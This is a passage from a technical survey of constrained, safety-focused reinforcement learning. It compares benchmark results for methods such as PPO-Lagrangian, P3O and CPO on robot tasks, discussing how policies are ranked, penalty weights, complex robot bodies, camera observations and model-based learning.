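CRAX has three such cases among its 24 combinations of task and level. Two are the easiest levels of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged walker should avoid hazards, and Humanoid Height, where a humanoid should stay below a low ceiling. The third is the middle level of Walker Pathway, where unconstrained PPO has a cost of 21.8. Passing these cases is weak evidence that a constrained method can enforce a limit. PPOSauté passes only six of the 24 combinations, including these three.

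The rewards on such tasks are still informative. On the easiest level of Humanoid Height, PPO-Lagrangian earns a reward of 2,793, while unconstrained PPO earns 5,230. No method's cost exceeded the limit during training, so the multiplier should have stayed at zero and the two methods should have behaved alike. The difference may arise because the implementation updates the multiplier using a limit per step, d/T, where T is the length of an episode. If T is the full 1,000 steps, a humanoid that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 5 is far below the limit of 25 per episode, but its cost per step is 0.05, twice the 0.025 allowed. The multiplier would then rise unnecessarily. Chance differences between runs may also contribute.

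Whether a limit binds also depends on the learning algorithm. On the same task, SAC trained only for reward exceeds the limit of 25, while PPO doesn't. A better learner may find faster and more dangerous behaviour, so a limit that seems irrelevant now may matter once training improves.

### Rules for ranking policies

Ray and colleagues rank every agent that violates the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. When two agents both satisfy the constraint and have trained for the same length of time, one dominates the other if it is at least as good on both reward and cost rate and strictly better on one. Dominance leaves many pairs unranked, because an agent with more reward often has a higher cost rate too. They accept that other situations call for other ranking rules.

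A fixed penalty gives every policy a single score, J − wC, where w is the weight on cost. A milder version subtracts only w times the excess over the limit. Researchers can also compare frontiers by training each method with many settings and checking which method earns more reward at each cost. *SHAPO* (2026), which modifies the policy update of existing safe methods, compares frontiers this way. It notes that settings such as the initial multiplier shift a Lagrangian method along the trade-off, and reports that its modification gave a better frontier in every setting tested.

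Suppose the cost limit is 25, a slow policy earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 24.9, and a fast policy earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 25.1.

| Rule | Preferred policy |
|---|---|
| Any violator ranks below any satisfier | Slow |
| Dominance in reward and episodic cost | Neither |
| Reward minus w × cost | Fast, unless w is above 50 |
| Reward minus w × excess over the limit | Fast, unless w is above 100 |
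| Highest reward at a cost of 25, with mixing | Fast |

The last row assumes that the robot can stand still outside the hazards, with no reward and no cost. If it stands still in one episode out of 250 and uses the fast policy in the others, its average cost is just under 25 and its average reward is 19.9. The rule with the sharp cutoff therefore rejects the fast policy, even though this trivial change would make it acceptable and still give almost twice the reward of the slow policy.

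There are still good reasons for a sharp cutoff. Some limits have a physical basis, such as the radiation dose that destroys a circuit. Adding a tolerance only moves the cutoff, because if 25.5 is acceptable, the same dispute arises at 25.6. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because relaxing it is visible, whereas lowering a penalty weight relaxes the requirement just as much but can look like routine tuning. Their example is a language model that must produce no unsafe responses but ends up producing a few in exchange for slightly more helpful answers.

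One argument against a sharp cutoff is that harm rarely rises suddenly when cost crosses the limit. A cost just above the limit may be tolerable even if reducing cost below the limit has no further benefit. In these benchmarks the limit of 25 is a convention, and a test of 128 episodes is usually too small to distinguish 24.9 from 25.1. Ray and colleagues themselves relax the rule when they compare algorithms across tasks, asking for an average violation of zero or "within noise of zero". A sharp cutoff seems right for approving a particular robot against a limit that somebody has justified, but it discards too much information for deciding which training method is better.

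### How the rule changes the winner in CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues count how often each method is safe and how often it has the highest reward among the safe methods, which they call a win. The first two columns of figures below give their counts for eight tasks at three levels each. The other two are calculated from their detailed results. One counts wins when costs up to 25.5 are accepted as safe. The other is the average, over all 24 cases, of the method's reward as a share of the best safe reward in that case, with unsafe results counted as zero.

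| Method | Safe | Wins | Wins, costs up to 25.5 allowed | Average share of best safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 | 1 | 55% |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 | 5 | 40% |
| PPOPID | 79% | 1 | 1 | 48% |
| P3O | 71% | 8 | 8 | 58% |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 | 5 | 30% |
| PPOCost (fixed penalty) | 50% | 1 | 1 | 39% |
| PPOSauté | 25% | 1 | 1 | 18% |
| PPO (no constraint) | 12% | 2 | 2 | 12% |

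PPO-Lagrangian is the safest method by a clear margin and fails only once, with a cost of 25.3. But it wins no more often than PPO, which doesn't account for cost and wins twice because the cost limit doesn't restrict the policy in those cases. P3O has the most wins but fails in seven of the 24 cases, with costs between 25.2 and 29.0.

Counting wins exaggerates the gap between P3O and PPO-Lagrangian. PPO-Lagrangian often comes close to the best safe reward without reaching it, so its average share of that reward is 55%, against 58% for P3O. FOCOPS has the second-highest number of wins but only the fourth-highest average share, because it does very well in navigation but hardly learns to walk. A method can also win with almost no reward. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O wins with a reward of 0.1, while the other safe methods earn 0.0.

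The extra tolerance of 0.5 changes three of the 24 winners. One of these cases, the easiest level of Point Goal, closely resembles the invented example of the slow and fast policies:

| Method | Reward | Cost | Reward − 1 × cost | Reward − 0.4 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 37.2 | 25.1 | 12.1 | 27.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 | 24.9 | 9.4 | 24.3 |
| PPOCost | 27.1 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 23.0 |
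| PPO | 36.6 | 100.4 | −63.8 | −3.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian scores best under the sharp cutoff, PPOCost with a penalty weight of 1 (the weight used in its training), and FOCOPS with a weight of 0.4. FOCOPS also earns more reward than unconstrained PPO at a quarter of the cost. A robot that used the FOCOPS policy in 98.7% of episodes and the PPOCost policy in the rest would earn a reward of 37.1 at a cost of 24.9, which is more reward than PPO-Lagrangian earns at the same cost. Judged by the reward-cost frontier, FOCOPS is therefore the better method for this task, although PPO-Lagrangian wins by the official count.

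### Fixed penalties in theory

A designer who knew the slope of the frontier could use it as a fixed penalty weight instead of a changing multiplier. Spoor and colleagues cite a proof that constrained reinforcement learning has no duality gap, which means the Lagrangian and constrained problems have the same optimal value. But where the frontier is straight, many policies with different costs are equally good at the correct weight, so the weight doesn't determine the cost.

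Ramirez and colleagues, who write about deep learning in general, object that the right weight may not exist. Their example is to minimise cos x while keeping sin x within a limit, for x between 0 and π/2. If −cos x is the reward and sin x is the cost, the best reward within a cost limit of 0.6 is −0.8. But any weight below 1 leads to x = π/2, with a reward of 0 and a cost of 1, and any weight above 1 leads to x = 0, with a reward of −1 and a cost of 0. No weight leads to a cost of 0.6, because the frontier curves in such a way that the best weighted sum is always at one of its ends.

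In reinforcement learning, this objection largely disappears when the limit is on average cost, because the agent can mix behaviours across episodes. An agent that chooses x = π/2 in 60% of episodes and x = 0 in the rest has an average cost of 0.6 and an average reward of −0.4, which is better than the constrained solution's −0.8. The objection still applies when the limit is on the worst episodes, or when designers need a single predictable behaviour.

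Penalising only the excess over the limit avoids some of these difficulties, but the shape of the penalty matters. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, generally solve the constrained problem exactly only as their coefficient grows without bound. With a penalty of ρ times the squared excess, the agent keeps increasing its cost until the marginal penalty, 2ρ times the excess, equals the slope of the frontier. If the slope is 0.4 and ρ is 1, the agent ends 0.2 above the limit, and a larger ρ shrinks this excess without eliminating it. A penalty proportional to the excess, as in P3O, can stop the agent exactly at the limit if its weight is at least 0.4 in this example. *CSPO* warns that large coefficients make training noisier and the agent overly cautious.

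### Fixed penalties in experiments

Spoor and colleagues also compared the best fixed multiplier from their sweep with two automatic updates, the ordinary one and the PID version. They used limits of 10 and 25 for navigation and 25 and 400 for the speed tasks, with ten runs each. No update mechanism was consistently best, and the ranking depended on the limit. The fixed multiplier had the advantage of being chosen from 25 values, a search that the designer of a new robot would have to run too. But the results of one search can be used for every limit, whereas a Lagrangian method has to be retrained for each.

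The CRAX results support both sides, because PPOCost uses the same penalty weight on every task. On the easiest level of Point Circle, it earns a reward of 103.8 at a cost of 11.9, which is more reward at less cost than PPO-Lagrangian, PPOPID, P3O and FOCOPS. It also beats these four methods on the middle level. On the hardest level, its cost is 38.1, and on the three levels of Point Push its costs are 151, 333 and 418. A fixed penalty can evidently match constrained methods when its weight suits the task, but the same weight may fail badly on another task or level.

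*Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports more success with a constant weight. The method penalises only predicted cost above a limit, and a weight of 5 was effective on six tasks, from robot control to driving. But the method also corrects unsafe actions afterwards, so the penalty did not have to enforce the limit alone.

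Other experiments suggest that the weight can matter less than expected. *MC-CPO* (2026) studied tutoring software that should hold a student's attention without neglecting learning. It varied the penalty from 0.05 to 5 and found no sensitivity to it in its larger experiments, but it also notes that an agent may keep exploiting the engagement reward if that reward outweighs the penalty. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) studied an agent that must reach a goal without entering lava. When the penalty was part of the reward, even the smallest weight, 0.01, reduced lava visits almost to the minimum.

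The training algorithm probably explains the lava result. Group relative policy optimisation scores each attempt against a group of others and rescales the differences. If no attempt in a group reaches the goal, the attempts differ only in their lava penalties, and rescaling makes a penalty of 0.01 as influential as a penalty of 1. When the experimenters rescaled reward and penalty separately before combining them, the agent reached the goal more often.

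Studies that favour learned multipliers often compare them with a poorly chosen penalty. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), agents had to collect data and then reach their final positions. They needed 18.1 steps on average with a Lagrangian penalty, 27.8 with no penalty for missing the final positions, and 105.8 with a large fixed penalty. The fixed penalty was clearly too large, since agents were slower with it than with none, so the result is weak evidence of how a well-tuned one would perform. *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants* (2024) offers a fairer comparison because it tried several fixed weights, and its learned multipliers still had the lowest violation rate.

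### Tuning the multiplier

The strongest practical argument for a learned multiplier is that its step size should be easier to choose than a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues tested this on a classifier that had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one class. They tried the same 20 values, spread over six orders of magnitude, both as penalty weights and as step sizes. Fifteen of the step sizes brought the classifier within one percentage point of the target, but none of the penalty weights did. They concede that a finer search might find a suitable weight and that moderate tuning is often adequate in practice. The experiment also did not involve reinforcement learning, where costs are noisier and depend on the agent's behaviour.

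Results differ on how sensitive PPO-Lagrangian is to the step size of its multiplier. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues tried step sizes of 3, 10 and 30, with three runs each. The final cost stayed between 24.5 and 25.2 on Point Goal and Point Push, but ranged from 22.3 to 28.3 on Reacher Reach, a robot arm task. The reward on Point Push ranged from 23.7 to 39.4. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) reports that PPO-Lagrangian is sensitive to the step size and often trains unstably or settles on a poor trade-off. This finding may reflect the paper's interest in promoting a rival method, or it may reflect different tasks, since results varied even among the three tasks in CRAX.

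A learned multiplier can depend on the search used to choose a fixed one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000. For its fixed-penalty baseline, it chose the value with the lowest violation rate among those that did not clearly reduce reward. In a task with a simulated car, every value reduced reward too much, so it used 0.3, which came closest to meeting the reward condition. This search also determined the upper bound and step size of the paper's adaptive multiplier.

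Newer update rules are designed to make the multiplier steadier. For a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier jumps from zero to its maximum as the cost passes the limit. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the objective so that the best multiplier can lie between zero and the maximum. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. The ordinary and PID updates are special cases of this method. The paper reports smaller swings in cost, though so far only in simulation.

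Settings unrelated to safety can matter more than any of this. On the easiest level of Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues tightened PPO's limit on changes to an action's probability from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian's reward rose from 25.3 to 81.2, with a cost of 24.9. PPOPID and P3O improved to 81.4 and 82.1, but with costs of 25.1 and 25.9. In the benchmark's main results, FOCOPS wins this task with a reward of 64.3, but with the new setting and the sharp cutoff, PPO-Lagrangian would win.

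## Scaling to complex robot bodies and camera images

The wheeled robot in most of the examples so far has two motors and cannot fall over. Researchers call harder problems "high-dimensional", a term that covers several kinds of difficulty. A method that handles one kind may fail on another.

### What "high-dimensional" can mean

A task can be high-dimensional because the policy receives many sensor readings or pixels, or because it controls many actuators (usually motors). The robot's body can also have many degrees of freedom, the independent ways it can move, including movements that no motor drives directly, such as tipping over. Longer episodes and more constraints or agents make a problem bigger in other ways.

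These quantities do not rise together, as six of the robots in the CRAX benchmark of Tomilin and colleagues show:

| Robot | Sensor readings | Actuators | Degrees of freedom | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 62 | 2 | 3 | 0.008 |
| Reacher (arm with two links) | 11 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Walker (two legs, moves in a vertical plane) | 17 | 6 | 9 | 0.008 |
| Ant (four legs) | 27 | 8 | 15 | 0.05 |
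| Spider (six legs) | 35 | 12 | 19 | 0.05 |
| Humanoid | 376 | 17 | 23 | 0.015 |

Point has more than twice as many readings as Ant but only a quarter as many actuators. Point has only three degrees of freedom, so its own movement can be described with few readings. Nearly all the readings must therefore come from its compass and its lidar, which senses how near objects are in each direction.

A robot can also have many readings that add little information. Humanoid's movement can be described with 23 speeds and about as many positions, but most of its 376 readings are other quantities, such as the inertia of its body parts and the forces of its actuators. In Zhao and colleagues' GUARD benchmark, a six-joint arm has 97 readings, 84 of them from motion sensors and magnetometers on its links. Because the arm's base is fixed, its six joint angles, six joint speeds and motor torques would be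 enough to calculate nearly all of those 84.

A paper's largest dimension is therefore a weak indicator of how hard its robots are to control. *SB-TRPO* (2025), a recent method for strict constraints, was tested on states of up to 88 numbers, far more than Spider's 35. But its tasks are navigating with lidar and keeping two simple robots, a one-legged hopper and a swimmer, within speed limits. The same robot name can also refer to different bodies. The humanoid has 17 actuators in CRAX, 10 in the original CPO experiments and 6 in GUARD, where its arms are fixed.

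Changing the robot usually changes several things at once. Replacing Point with Ant in the same goal task changes the numbers of sensor readings, actuators and joints. Ant can also fall, which ends the episode early. Each time step is longer with Ant, so a full episode of 1,000 steps lasts 50 seconds instead of 8.

The same cost limit also allows different amounts of unsafe behavior depending on the robot and the task. If each unsafe step costs 1, a limit of 25 allows Point 0.2 seconds of unsafe time per episode and Ant 1.25 seconds. The same limit allows 12.5% of steps to be unsafe in CRAX's arm task, which lasts 200 steps, but only 1.25% in its humanoid speed task, which lasts 2,000.

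### A test that isolates one dimension

To test whether the number of actuators matters, an experimenter could split each of the wheeled robot's two motors into eight small ones and drive each wheel with the average of their commands. The policy would then have 16 actions instead of 2, while the body, sensors, hazards and best possible behaviour would stay the same. If the commands vary randomly and independently, the average of eight varies only about 35% as much as one command, so the robot would explore less. To correct for this, the experimenter would have to make the random variation in each command about 2.8 times as large.

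Researchers also need to train each version of the robot without a cost limit, since extra actuators may slow all learning. Suppose splitting the motors reduces the reward of unconstrained agents from 36 to 30 and that of constrained agents from 34 to 15, and the constrained agents meet the limit both before and after the split. The unconstrained agents lose a sixth of their reward and the constrained agents lose more than half, so the extra actuators make it harder to earn reward within the limit, beyond their effect on learning in general.

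Similar tests are possible for the other dimensions. An experimenter could add sensors that repeat existing readings, unlock a joint that has no motor, double both the episode length and the cost limit, or increase the number of constraints by giving each group of hazards its own limit. CRAX's main results, by contrast, cover only one robot per task, so they cannot separate the effect of the body from that of the task.

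### How complexity makes a limit harder to meet

Cost estimates get worse in several ways as problems grow. In Ray and colleagues' Safety Gym experiments, each policy update for the Point and Car robots used 30 episodes. If episodic costs have a standard deviation of 30, as in an earlier example, the average over 30 episodes is typically off by about 5.5. An algorithm that aims for an average cost of 25 may then be reacting to noise.

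The algorithm also must work out which actions caused the cost. A 1,000-step episode with Point contains 2,000 motor commands, while a 2,000-step episode with Humanoid contains 34,000. Most of these commands have nothing to do with a given violation, but the algorithm can learn this only from data.

Policy updates are also approximate, and the approximation depends on the number of actuators. The policies in these benchmarks typically choose each motor command at random around its own average, so the probability of a complete action is the product of its commands' probabilities. In CRAX, PPO limits the increase in an action's probability to 30%. If all the commands become equally more probable, a robot with two actuators reaches this limit when each command's probability has risen by 14%, while a robot with 17 actuators reaches it after a rise of 1.6%. A complex robot may therefore need many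 more updates to make the same change to each joint.

CPO uses a linear approximation to predict how small changes in the policy will affect the cost. This is often reasonable for a wheeled robot. With a legged robot, a slightly different step can determine whether a foot lands, slips or misses the ground, so the true change in cost may be far from the prediction.

Each additional limit adds another chance of failure. If training has a 5% chance of breaking each of ten limits, and these failures are independent, about 40% of training runs will break at least one.

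Probably the most serious problem is that a legged robot must discover how to move and what to avoid at the same time. The following invented rewards and costs illustrate this:

| Behaviour | Reward | Cost | Reward − 0.1 × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moving clumsily | 2 | 40 | −2 |
| Walking skilfully around hazards | 20 | 20 | 18 |

An agent trained only for reward passes through the clumsy stage because even clumsy movement earns some reward. But once the multiplier exceeds 0.05, clumsy movement scores worse than standing still, and small adjustments to the policy lead back to standing. Skilful walking scores far better than either, but the agent has no experience of it. While the robot stands still, the multiplier falls until moving scores better than standing again, so the agent may get further chances to learn to walk. By then, however, its policy may have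 become less random, and it may explore too little to use them.

### Safety Gym's four-legged robot

The earliest large comparison, from 2019, fits this account. Ray and colleagues trained the same methods on Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo, which has three actuators in each leg. These are the final rewards as a share of the reward of unconstrained PPO, averaged over six tasks per robot with three training runs per task:

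| Method | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |
| TRPO, no constraint | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |

PPO-Lagrangian's normalised violation was low for both Point (0.054) and Doggo (0.021), but it earned no reward on Doggo, so the lower violation there doesn't show that it handled Doggo better. CPO kept more than half of PPO's reward on Doggo, but its violation rose from 0.353 for Point to 1.065 for Doggo.

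Doggo trained for 100 million steps with about 1,700 policy updates, compared with 10 million steps and about 330 updates for the wheeled robots, Point and Car, so too little training is not an obvious explanation. Agents trained only for reward learned to walk, which shows that the body was not too difficult by itself. Ray and colleagues conclude that the constrained methods struggled with the combination of walking and safety. They designed Doggo so that random movements would carry it some distance without making it fall, so it probably entered hazards long before it could steer around them.

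Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations, which occurred with all three robots, to approximation errors, and suspect that their tasks were harder than those in the original CPO experiments. They also left out a learned predictor of failures that the original experiments used to adjust the costs, and this may have put CPO at a disadvantage. They tuned every method's settings by hand and warn that these settings may not show any method at its best.

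Adding hazards also made the tasks harder for the same robots. Averaged over the three robots, PPO-Lagrangian's reward as a fraction of PPO's fell by nearly two thirds, from 0.354 on the easier level to 0.126 on the harder one.

### When low cost means that the robot has not learned

Low cost is evidence of safe behaviour only if the robot also performs its task. In one recorded episode of CRAX's easiest Point Goal level, the CRPO agent reached 31 goals and unconstrained PPO reached 33. CRPO's average cost on this level is 24.8 and PPO's is 100.4, so CRPO kept its cost low by steering around hazards.

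Tasks on which the limit doesn't bind, such as the easiest level of CRAX's Walker Pathway, offer another check, because a constrained method has no need to give up reward there:

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 9,137 | 16.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 8,974 | 16.6 |
| PPO, no constraint | 8,262 | 15.0 |
| PPOPID | 4,633 | 12.6 |
| CRPO | 1,147 | 7.3 |
| FOCOPS | 877 | 6.2 |

FOCOPS has the lowest cost in this table, but it gets only about a tenth of PPO's reward. The limit cannot explain such a large loss, so FOCOPS probably failed to learn to walk well. Walker has only six actuators, so this kind of failure may not require a complex body.

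In its results tables, *SB-TRPO* highlights a method as the safest only if the method also earns positive reward, and as the best in reward only if at least half of its episodes are safe. The positive-reward condition excludes robots that stand still and earn nothing, though a robot that barely moves could still qualify. A threshold such as 20% of the unconstrained agent's reward would be stricter.

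### Whether the body or the constraint is harder

GUARD seems well suited to testing how results change with the robot's body, since its robots range from a swimmer with two actuators to a walker with ten. Zhao and colleagues compared three groups of methods on a task with eight hazards and ordered the robots by degrees of freedom. They were surprised to find no clear trend in either reward or cost.

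The type of robot mattered more. On the arms, Lagrangian methods had difficulty earning reward, while methods that correct unsafe actions before the robot carries them out did well on both reward and cost. On robots with legs or linked segments, Lagrangian methods had the lowest costs and mediocre but consistent rewards, while the methods that correct actions failed to learn safe behaviour, particularly on the four-legged Ant. One of these methods assumes that cost changes linearly with the action. That assumption worked on the drone and the arm with three joints but was too inaccurate for Ant. CPO and its variant PCPO kept their rewards high on all the robots, but their costs became a problem once the body passed a certain complexity.

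No refinement helped on every robot. PCPO first improves the reward, then moves the policy back towards satisfying the constraint. It made the drone much safer than CPO did, but often made other robots slightly less safe. On the arm with six joints, it reduced reward without improving safety. Another variant replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a network that gives each state its own. It earned steadier rewards across robots but was less safe, especially with the swimmer and Ant.

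These comparisons call for caution. Every method has a cost limit of zero, and Lagrangian methods also struggled to earn reward under that limit in Safety Gym, so their mediocre rewards here may be partly due to the limit. Scores are also relative to unconstrained TRPO, so, like Safety Gym's normalised violation, they can be lower on a more dangerous task even if the robot is in danger more often.

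When Zhao and colleagues replaced GUARD's fixed hazards with "ghosts" that move towards the robot, TRPO's cost rose for every robot, and most constrained methods on Point had lower relative costs than before. The lower relative costs show only that these methods avoided a larger share of the danger. The robots may still have been less safe than among fixed hazards, although Zhao and colleagues take the result as a sign that the methods are resilient to harder constraints.

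The Safety-Gymnasium results of Ji and colleagues point more strongly to the kind of constraint. Their tables compare nine methods. One of them has by far the highest cost in every row below, as expected of an agent that ignores the constraint. The other columns give the ranges for the remaining eight:

| Task | Reward and cost of the method with the highest cost | Rewards of the others | Costs of the others |
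|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid with a speed limit | 9,118 at 960 | 5,864 to 6,621 | 0 to 59.9 |
| Hopper with a speed limit | 2,378 at 543 | 1,348 to 1,716 | 5.4 to 22.3 |
| Ant with a speed limit | 5,900 at 944 | 2,276 to 3,297 | 3.6 to 23.6 |
| Racing car among hazards | 9.6 at 158 | −0.4 to 1.2 | 14.3 to 109.9 |

The humanoid has the most complex body, but the eight methods earned 64% to 73% of the highest reward on it, and seven of them had costs below 25. On the racing car, which has far fewer moving parts, only two methods had costs below 25, and their rewards were about 5% of the highest.

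A likely reason is that a speed limit lets the agent learn to move before it has to learn to obey the constraint. A humanoid that can barely walk is too slow to break the limit, and once it moves faster, it can slow down to comply. The car, however, encounters hazards as soon as it starts driving. Rewards for humanoids also usually include a fixed bonus for staying upright, which a speed limit doesn't reduce, so the percentages may somewhat overstate the methods' performance. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the idea that complex bodies alone make constrained methods fail.

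CRAX provides an even cleaner comparison, because the three levels of Spider Lift differ only in the number of feet that the robot should keep off the floor:

| Method | Two restricted feet | Three | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 16.8 | 17.0 | 15.6 |
| P3O | 16.6 | 13.6 | 0.1 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 15.5 | 4.9 | 0.0 |

The numbers are rewards, and both constrained methods met the limit at every level. PPO's reward hardly changes, so the robot can walk equally well throughout, but the constrained methods lose almost all their reward. The experiment doesn't show why. With four feet restricted, the robot can put weight only on its two middle legs for nearly the whole episode, and perhaps no policy can walk like that within the limit. Showing that learning failed would require first finding a policy that succeeds, for example by designing a gait by hand.

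In another CRAX experiment, the learning algorithm evidently limited the reward. Tomilin and colleagues combined SAC, which reuses stored experience, with a Lagrange multiplier. On the easiest level of Humanoid Height, this method earned a reward of 4,988 within the cost limit, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,719 with the same number of simulated steps. A poor result from one algorithm on a complex body is therefore weak evidence that the body and the constraint are incompatible. But SAC with a multiplier earned less than PPO-Lagrangian on Point Goal and Ant Velocity, where its costs of 5.4 and 0.4 were less than half the limit.

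### Learning to move before learning to be safe

If the main difficulty is learning both things together, it should help to separate them. Tomilin and colleagues tried two ways of doing this on the hardest level of four tasks. In curriculum learning, the agent trained on the easy, middle and hard levels in turn, with a third of the usual steps on each. In transfer, unconstrained PPO trained on the hardest level for half of the steps, and a constrained method then continued from its policy. They compared both with constrained training on the hardest level from the start:

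| Task | Curriculum | Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | No improvement | No improvement |
| Reacher Reach | Better for every method except PPOPID | All methods except FOCOPS exceeded the limit |
| Walker Pathway | Better | Better |
| Humanoid Height | Better | No improvement |

The curriculum helped on both tasks in which the robot must learn to walk or crouch. On the easiest levels of these tasks, unconstrained PPO already meets the cost limit, so the first third of the curriculum let the agent learn to move with little interference from the constraint. This can't be the whole explanation, since the curriculum also helped the arm in Reacher Reach, where the limit binds at every level.

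The success of transfer may depend mainly on how far the unconstrained policy is from a safe one. On the hardest level of Walker Pathway, PPO has a cost of 36.7, so its policy needs only moderate changes to meet the limit of 25. Direct training on this task produced overly cautious walkers with costs far below the limit, and the transferred agents came closer to it. On Reacher Reach, PPO has a cost of 105.6, and its policy has presumably learned to sweep the arm straight through the hazards. Unlearning this behavior may be harder than learning the task from scratch. PPO's costs on the other two tasks, 53.8 for Humanoid Height and 192.7 for Point Goal, fit this pattern, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

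Transfer is also a poor choice when training itself can do harm. Half of the training ignores the cost, so the robot may spend months violating the constraint even if the final policy is safe. It would make more sense to train the robot to walk on an empty floor and add the hazards later, similar to a curriculum that starts with no danger.

### Learning from camera images

A camera increases the number of readings without changing the robot's body. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, about 200 times as many as Point's usual readings. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on such images, with ten runs each, on the easiest level of the eight CRAX tasks. The camera was either on the robot or outside it. A convolutional network, a standard type for images, turned each image into a shorter list of features, and randomly shifting the images by small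 amounts made training more robust.

On the three tasks with the Point robot, every method earned less reward from the robot's own camera than from the usual readings, and less still from the outside camera. With the outside camera, no method learned to push the block in Point Push. With images, results also varied more between runs, and the constrained methods had more trouble keeping their costs within the limit, especially with the outside camera. The agents therefore did worse on both reward and safety when they used images, rather than trading one for the other.

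On the other five tasks, no method learned a meaningful policy from images, not even unconstrained PPO, which has no cost to consider. These tasks therefore don't yet measure how well a constrained method would keep an agent safe.

The number of pixels is probably only part of the problem. Each agent received a single picture at a time, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. In the humanoid speed task, the agent had no direct way to tell whether it was breaking the speed limit, and balancing on two legs is also difficult without a sense of speed. The robot's own camera can't show what is behind it, whereas lidar covers every direction. The image agents also used different networks from the others, so the type of observation wasn't the only difference between them.

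CRAX already supports a more informative test, because the policy and the networks that predict reward and cost can each receive different observations. An experimenter could give the policy images but give the cost network exact positions and speeds during training. If costs then stayed within the limit, poor cost prediction would be the likely cause of the violations. If they did not, the policy probably couldn't detect the hazards from images. Another useful variant would supply joint angles and speeds as numbers and use the camera only to find hazards, which is closer to how a real legged robot works.

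*HASARD* (2025), an earlier benchmark by Tristan Tomilin, Meng Fang and Mykola Pechenizkiy, takes a different approach to vision by using the engine of a first-person shooter game. The agent has to interpret a three-dimensional scene, but it steers a game character and doesn't have to coordinate legs. This makes *HASARD* a purer test of safe behaviour from images than a walking task, but it provides no evidence about complex bodies.

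*HASARD* also includes results from a human player, averaged over ten episodes, next to those of PPOPID with a simplified set of actions. Such a reference shows whether a good reward is achievable at a given cost, and Spider Lift lacks one. Ten episodes give only a rough figure, however, and human results would be difficult to collect for a six-legged robot because hardly anyone could control its twelve actuators by hand.

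The speed of the game engine matters because learning from images takes a lot of experience. On the same computer, PPO-Lagrangian with default settings processed only 180 frames per second on a Safety-Gymnasium task, far fewer than in *HASARD*. At 180 frames per second, the 500 million steps of a CRAX training run would take about 32 days. But the default settings exaggerate the difference. Tomilin and colleagues later ran many copies of Safety-Gymnasium environments in parallel and measured between 3,000 and 20,000 simulated steps per second, though these measurements did not include training.

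### Learning a model of the environment

The methods so far learn directly from what happens to the robot. A model-based method first learns to predict what will happen. For camera images, it typically repeats these steps:

1. The agent collects images together with its actions, rewards and costs.
2. A network compresses each image into a short list of numbers and learns to predict how this list will change after an action, and what reward and cost will follow.
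3. The algorithm uses these predictions to simulate many possible futures, and chooses actions or improves the policy to gain reward at an acceptable predicted cost.
4. The agent acts in the real environment, and the new data improve the model.

Ray and colleagues considered such methods especially promising for safe training, because an agent can learn from imagined collisions instead of repeating real ones. These models also usually retain information from earlier images, which lets them infer speed. That would address one handicap of the image agents in CRAX.

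Their weakness is that the agent can come to depend on errors in the model. Choosing the plan with the lowest predicted cost favours plans whose cost the model underestimates, just as keeping the best of ten tested policies favours those that were lucky in testing. If an algorithm compares 500 plans that all have a true cost of 25, and its predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 5, the plan that looks safest will have a predicted cost of about 10. The agent finds out that the true cost is 25 only when it carries out the plan.

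*SafeDreamer* (2023) applies this approach to five Safety-Gymnasium tasks, four with the Point robot and one with Car. Its agents have both a forward and a rear view, a change from Safety Gym that gives planning methods more information. All the paper's experiments use the same settings, so comparisons within it can be fair. A comparison with an agent that has only a forward camera could not separate the benefit of the model from that of seeing behind the robot.

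*SafeDreamer*'s scores are also not comparable with CRAX's, even where the tasks have similar names. CRAX's Point Goal has more goals and denser hazards of different shapes and sizes inside a walled arena, and Tomilin and colleagues say that its scores cannot be compared with published Safety-Gymnasium results. *HASARD*'s rewards are not comparable either, because they come from different games.

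Equal cost limits would not solve the problem either. In Safety Gym, each step in a hazard costs 1. In CRAX, the cost of a round hazard that the robot can drive through grows from zero at the edge to its full value at the centre. If the full value is 1, a robot halfway between edge and centre incurs a cost of 0.5 per step, so a limit of 25 allows it 50 steps there, compared with 25 steps in a Safety Gym hazard.

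A direct comparison would train a model-based method and a method such as PPO-Lagrangian on the same tasks, with the same cameras, cost function, limit and number of steps. Tomilin and colleagues included no model-based methods in CRAX. *SafeDreamer*'s experiments on Safety-Gymnasium use only Point and Car, so they do not test whether a learned model would help a legged robot walk safely from images.

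## Methods that block unsafe actions

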